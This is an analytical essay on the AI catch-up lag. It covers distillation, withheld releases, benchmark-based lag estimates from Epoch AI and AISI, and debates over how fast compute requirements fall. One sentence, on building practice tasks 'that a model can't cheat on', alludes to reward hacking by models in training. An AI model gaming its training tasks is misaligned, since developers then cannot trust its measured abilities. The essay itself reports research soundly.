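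Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where it has no training data or methods of its own, such as research-level physics. The lab can then use a frontier model's answers, typically to about a million questions, as its first set of examples. He expects the overall benefit to shrink as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's final ability.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which itself uses distillation, argues that losing access to American models would not massively slow Chinese labs. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already learned to reason without any example answers. A lab without a stronger model to learn from can also have its own model attempt each problem many times, train it on the correct answers and repeat, though this takes more compute than distillation.

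In his view, the real difficulties are building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on and checking its answers reliably. American labs pay human experts to write worked solutions, and Chinese labs could do the same. They prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble.

This argument is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. But the extra compute would be a greater burden for a follower with few chips than for a leader. Anthropic also says that some labs used Claude to write reinforcement learning tasks or grade answers, so a teacher model may help with some of the difficulties the Zyphra researcher describes.

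Many companies use distillation to put selected skills into small models that are cheap to run, rather than to match frontier models. The Straits Times article describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that the practice had spread from research into industry. According to the article, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

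### When the leader withholds the teacher

Followers can start collecting a frontier model's answers soon after its release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Followers can't collect a model's answers while the leader keeps it private, so they lose almost all of that time.

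The added delay has a limit, because a follower can also catch up without the teacher. Suppose it needs four months with access to the leader's model and seven months without it. Counting from the day the leader finishes the model, the lag is

lag = the smaller of (months withheld + 4) and 7

Withholding the model for two months lengthens the lag from four months to six, and withholding it for three months or more lengthens it to seven. If the leader waits six months, outsiders would see the follower's model come out only one month after the leader's, even though the real lag had grown to seven. Secrecy could also make the lag longer than seven months, because followers would not know what the leader had achieved.

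The releases of 2026 offer some evidence on how much follower labs need the newest frontier model's outputs. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late for Moonshot and Z.ai to have used its outputs to train Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. If so, neither lab needed Fable 5 to build these models, though both may have trained on outputs from older American models. Fable 5's outputs could still improve their next models, and a later release would have delayed that benefit too.

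Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that delaying or restricting the release of models such as Fable and Anthropic's Mythos would cause a temporary setback, mainly for independent labs. Large technology companies would suffer less because they have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos. Most labs with little compute are independent, so restrictions would probably hurt the labs with the fewest chips most.

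A leader can also release a model but hide its reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Google stopped showing Gemini's raw reasoning too, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely cause. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that summaries of a model's reasoning teach a student model less than the full text, but still help.

In the same study, researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on reasoning from three commercial models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, while training on questions and answers alone raised it only to 3 percent. Because the starting score was so low, part of the gain may come from the model learning how to set out an answer. On the harder MATH benchmark, training on the reasoning raised the score to between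 12 and 16 percent, not much better than the 11 percent from questions and answers alone.

Restrictions could also make followers stronger in the long run. Lambert cites an argument by Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital that labs that rely on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Blocking distillation would extend the leaders' advantage for a while but force followers to develop those techniques themselves.

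## What benchmark records show about the gap

On benchmarks, the catch-up lag is roughly three to ten months, depending on which labs and tests are compared and when two models count as equal. The most widely used figures come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

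### How Epoch AI counts the months

Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models for each calendar date. It takes the best open model released by that date and finds the last day on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag is the time between those two dates. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

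By this rule, open models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The rule favors followers, because it counts a model as equal to its rival even when it is probably worse. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would raise the 2026 figure to six months. Four months may also be low because the average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

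Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American models by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point of each other. The gap was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which came out that April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has since passed both o3 and GPT-5.

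The average lag is three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The stricter matching rule probably explains much of the difference. The open-weight comparison also includes American models such as Meta's Llama.

The choice of comparison rule can change the estimated gap by months, as it does for Kimi K2.6. That model came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which no earlier closed model matches exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can compare such a model with the next one above it, with the next one below it, or with a smooth line through the leaders' scores. The next model above, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), came out 5 months before Kimi K2.6, and the next one below, GPT-5 (150.0), came out 8.4 months before. A straight line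 between those two gives a lag of about 7 months. scaling01 prefers the smooth line because the other two methods underestimate or overestimate the gap.

### Cyber tasks and other tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's cyber index puts the lag at 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

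The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, though it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, according to The Decoder. Their tests included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but scored far below the leading American models, which averaged 76 percent.

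These results are consistent with a lag of a few months. If the leaders improve quickly, a model can match what they released half a year earlier and still be far behind their current best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many benchmarks. That matched a version of GPT-5.4 released only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

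GLM-5.2 therefore looks closer to the frontier on a general index than on AISI's hacking tasks. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, so a general index made of public benchmarks probably understates their lag. A lab with limited post-training compute may also have spent it on coding and mathematics, in which case its model really is further behind on other skills.

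An index also can't include models that leaders keep to themselves, so a lag measured from release dates misses part of the leaders' head start. A smaller error can exaggerate the lag, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Catch-up algorithmic progress, the factor a in the wait-or-start rule, lets followers match older frontier models with less compute. The usual estimate of about threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Scher tried to update it in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

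Scher picked a score on the Artificial Analysis index and listed the models that had reached it, in order of release. He kept those that had used less training compute than any before them, according to Epoch AI's estimates, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall. He then repeated this for other scores:

| Minimum score | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
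|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold |

The median is 16-fold a year. Scher's other headline figure, about 60-fold, is an average of the slopes on a logarithmic scale. He chose the weights himself and gave none to scores of 50 and above. The average depends heavily on the row for a score of 45. Without that row, and with the same weights, it drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

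That row is so steep partly because the first model to reach a score of 45, xAI's Grok 3, used about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score a week later with roughly a tenth as much, but Scher points out that this difference doesn't reflect a tenfold improvement discovered that week.

He also compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, a reduction equivalent to roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model costs more to run because it reasons at length before answering, which produces many more tokens.

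Scher forecast a 20-fold improvement for the following year, between his two headline figures, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. In one essay, Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and warns that fitting lines to a handful of models produces very noisy estimates. In an example from the same essay, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b far outscored GPT-3 on a general knowledge test after about the same amount of training compute, which implies a slower improvement of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

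Part of the difference between 3 and 20 comes from what each figure includes. Scher counts gains from both post-training and distillation, since a follower can use both. Researchers measuring how quickly new ideas improve the frontier often exclude distilled models, because those depend on a teacher model that someone else paid to train. Scher's broader measure is the right one for a lab trying to catch up, even if his estimate is rough.

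#### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that Scher's results came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. He thought the developers of these two models had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less compute. He wanted separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

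Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. He had also dropped the models on each line one at a time. Llama 3.1 405B mattered at only one score, and another model had more influence there. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong, but said the fall from 57 to 44 was still big, since he thought it came from Grok 3 alone.

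He still had a broader objection, that the results varied far too much. The yearly fall ranged from 1.2-fold to tens of thousands-fold, depending on the score and on which compute estimates Scher trusted, and including Grok 4 produced absurdly large numbers. Shah also gave reasons to think the method overestimates progress. Developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use, so lower training compute no longer means an equally large saving overall.

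Scher called the first two points important limitations. He was less worried about the cost of use, because if a model can do a task at all, it can usually do it at little cost. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, so by the end their views were fairly close.

#### The forecasts for September 2026

Both men made a forecast about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. They predicted the least training compute with which any model would reach 65 by 29 September 2026:

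| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80 percent interval (FLOP) | Implied fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13-fold |

The date has passed, but the index has changed too much for a direct check. The best model in the world scored 60 on the version that yaroslavvb used in June 2026. To check, somebody would have to score DeepSeek's old model on the new scale and then find the cheapest model that matches it.

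Epoch AI's index allows a rough substitute. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scores 144.9, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored the same as its experimental version on an earlier edition, scores 146.5. The difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI lists no training compute for the Qwen model, but the model uses 3 billion parameters per token, and an older Alibaba model with the same number took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If the new one took as much, the compute needed to reach this level fell almost sixfold in five months. That supports a rate well above threefold, but it can't show which forecaster was closer because both of their intervals include that value.

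#### What these rates mean for a follower

A follower that trains with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's model once the requirement has fallen tenfold. If its own compute is growing, it can do so sooner. The table gives the delay in months, before adding the time for the training run:

| Yearly fall in compute | Follower's compute constant | Follower's compute tripling each year |
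|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 13 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 8 |
| 20-fold | 9 | 7 |
| 60-fold | 7 | 5 |

For a lab with a tenth of the compute, the measured lags of four to seven months fit a rate of 20-fold or more much better than a rate of 3-fold. This only weakly supports Scher's estimate, because the lags and his trend lines are based on many of the same models, and any tuning to benchmarks would make the lags look shorter and the rate look faster.

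### Compute, shared methods and trade secrets

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, take a different approach and split up the differences between models statistically. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

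log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that everybody has learned, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than the rest, such as its data or engineering. By this equation, if a leader scores 80 percent, a follower with equal methods and a tenth of the compute would score about 64 percent.

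Shared progress made models 7.5 times as efficient between the first period and the last. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the periods' midpoints, and close to the old estimate for pretraining. The least compute used by any model to reach a low fixed score fell faster. It fell 50-fold among the major developers in a little over two years, or about sixfold a year, and almost 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. The lowest-compute model at any moment reflects shared progress, its developer's own methods and often some luck, which helps explain why Scher's rates are so much higher than 3.5-fold a year.

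Microsoft got 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic data, and the study counts the compute used to train a model but not the compute used by the teacher model that wrote the data. Microsoft's result therefore doesn't mean that it could match a frontier model with a sixtieth of the compute. Even after adjusting for release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models from the same company at the 10th, so a lab with good methods can still release an inefficient model.

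Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They conclude that a developer without access to the most compute will probably fall behind at the frontier, though it can still build small models cheaply.

The exact share is doubtful because the study appears to overstate the growth in the top model's compute, which it puts at almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 2 70B used 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27. Under Epoch AI's highest assumptions for the GPT-4.5 run, 100,000 H100s for 165 days, the chips could have done only about a third of this, even at full theoretical speed. The study's equation uses logarithms, which reduces the effect of the error, but the result probably still exaggerates the role of compute.

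### Whether the gap closes by itself

If each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the last, a leader's advantage should eventually shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, work this out for an extreme follower that never spends more than $1,000 on training. They use a scaling law of the kind described earlier:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

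Both sides benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, but the leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year. If they start level, the difference in loss grows at first, peaks after about 3.3 years and then declines. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the peak comes after about ten years.

However, a follower's lag can grow even while the gap in loss shrinks. In this model, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the follower's only 3.9-fold, so the lag grows by almost six months a year. After six years, the follower has the effective compute that the leader had after about three. A follower that always had a tenth of the leader's compute would stay about ten and a half months behind, while the gap in loss would shrink by a third each year. Whether a follower is really catching up in either case depends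 on how much the remaining gap in loss matters to users.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most abilities improve as loss falls, but some tasks magnify small differences between models. If a task needs five correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 77 percent of tasks, while one at 90 percent finishes 59 percent. In their model, leaders keep their advantage for longer on tasks with more steps. They are unsure whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, since models trained that way can learn skills they wouldn't learn from ordinary human text.

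The paper's own data are mixed. The best models that are cheap to run have quickly approached the best models overall. For models with limited training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, though the paper had to use parameter counts as a stand-in for compute. The frontier shows little sign of slowing. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Diminishing returns may close the gap one day, but they don't explain why followers are only a few months behind now.

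### Why lags are shorter than a full cycle

The measured lags seem too short for the work involved. On 1,024 chips, the experiments and final runs for Olmo 3 would take about 339 days. A lab that began such a project on the day of a rival's release would finish about eleven months later, yet the best open models are four to seven months behind.

Part of the answer is that these averages follow whichever lab is ahead at the time. Individual labs can be much further behind. The table compares five Chinese models with closed models that had already reached at least the same score, using Epoch AI's data:

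| Model | Released | Score | Earlier closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 146.6 | o3 | 9.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |

Z.ai's two models were eight to ten months behind, close to the length of a full cycle, and Moonshot's were five to six months behind. These lags are approximate because the scores have margins of error of several points. When several labs take turns releasing the best open model, the best open model at any given time is closer to the frontier than most of those labs are individually.

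The second reason is that labs rarely start from nothing when a rival releases a model. A lab that is six months into an eleven-month project at that point will release its own model five months later. Earlier work helps less when the rival's advance is a surprise, though DeepSeek already had its reinforcement learning algorithm when o1 came out.

Reusing a base model saves even more time. DeepSeek gained 13 points on Epoch AI's index between V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 in December 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the model's training compute rose only from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the gain therefore came from a series of updates that needed far less compute than the original pretraining. GLM-5.1 came out eight weeks after GLM-5 and scored 3 points higher, and Moonshot made a similar gain in twelve weeks. Neither interval is long enough for new research followed by a new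 pretraining run.

Early starts and reused base models can explain how a follower releases a new model within months, but not how that model matches one trained with much more compute. GPT-5 took about eleven times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, according to Epoch AI, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Better methods must account for some of this. Distillation probably reduces the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of skills, so it could account for a good part of the rest.

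Some of the remaining difference arises because benchmarks understate how far followers are behind. The measured lag of open models grows by two months if they have to beat the frontier score rather than statistically tie it, and counting unreleased frontier models would add more. If leaders typically hold back their best model for two months, a reported lag of four months becomes six, or eight with the stricter matching rule. Tuning to public tests could hide more of the lag, though AISI's figure of four to seven months on hacking tasks suggests that tuning doesn't explain most of the followers' apparent success. Early starts and reused base models are probably the most important reasons that followers catch up as quickly as they do, because release dates and compute estimates provide direct evidence for them. Distillation's contribution is harder to judge because labs seldom disclose it.

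### Why a steady lag doesn't reveal its cause

Different causes can produce the same lag. A follower with as much compute as the leader would stay seven months behind if it needed that long to work out and repeat each advance. Another follower might learn every method immediately but have a tenth of the leader's compute. It would also be seven months behind if the compute needed to match a given result fell 17-fold a year and its own compute tripled each year. A third lab might have the same lag because it learns methods more slowly but relies more on distillation.

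Epoch AI guesses that the lag is steady because the compute gap is steady. That is plausible, but the lag would also be steady if labs with less compute always took about the same time to copy a frontier release.

A change in how fast the leading labs improve could help separate these explanations. If other labs lag because copying takes time, faster progress at the frontier should widen the gap in benchmark points but leave the lag in months unchanged. If they lag because of a fixed compute gap, and both sides benefit from the faster progress, the lag in months should shrink while the gap in points stays the same.

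The leading labs began improving faster in April 2024. Chinese models were 14 months behind in May 2024 and about eight months behind at the end of 2025. A fixed compute gap would produce such a drop when the leaders speed up. But Chinese labs also gained experience, and reasoning models gave them a large improvement that they could copy cheaply. Either could have shortened the lag even if the leaders had not sped up.

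Epoch AI's published average gaps of 7 and 8 points don't show whether the gap has grown either, because Epoch AI recalculates its scale as it adds results. In its earlier comparison, it described the 7-point gap as similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, but the 2026 edition puts those two models less than 3 points apart.
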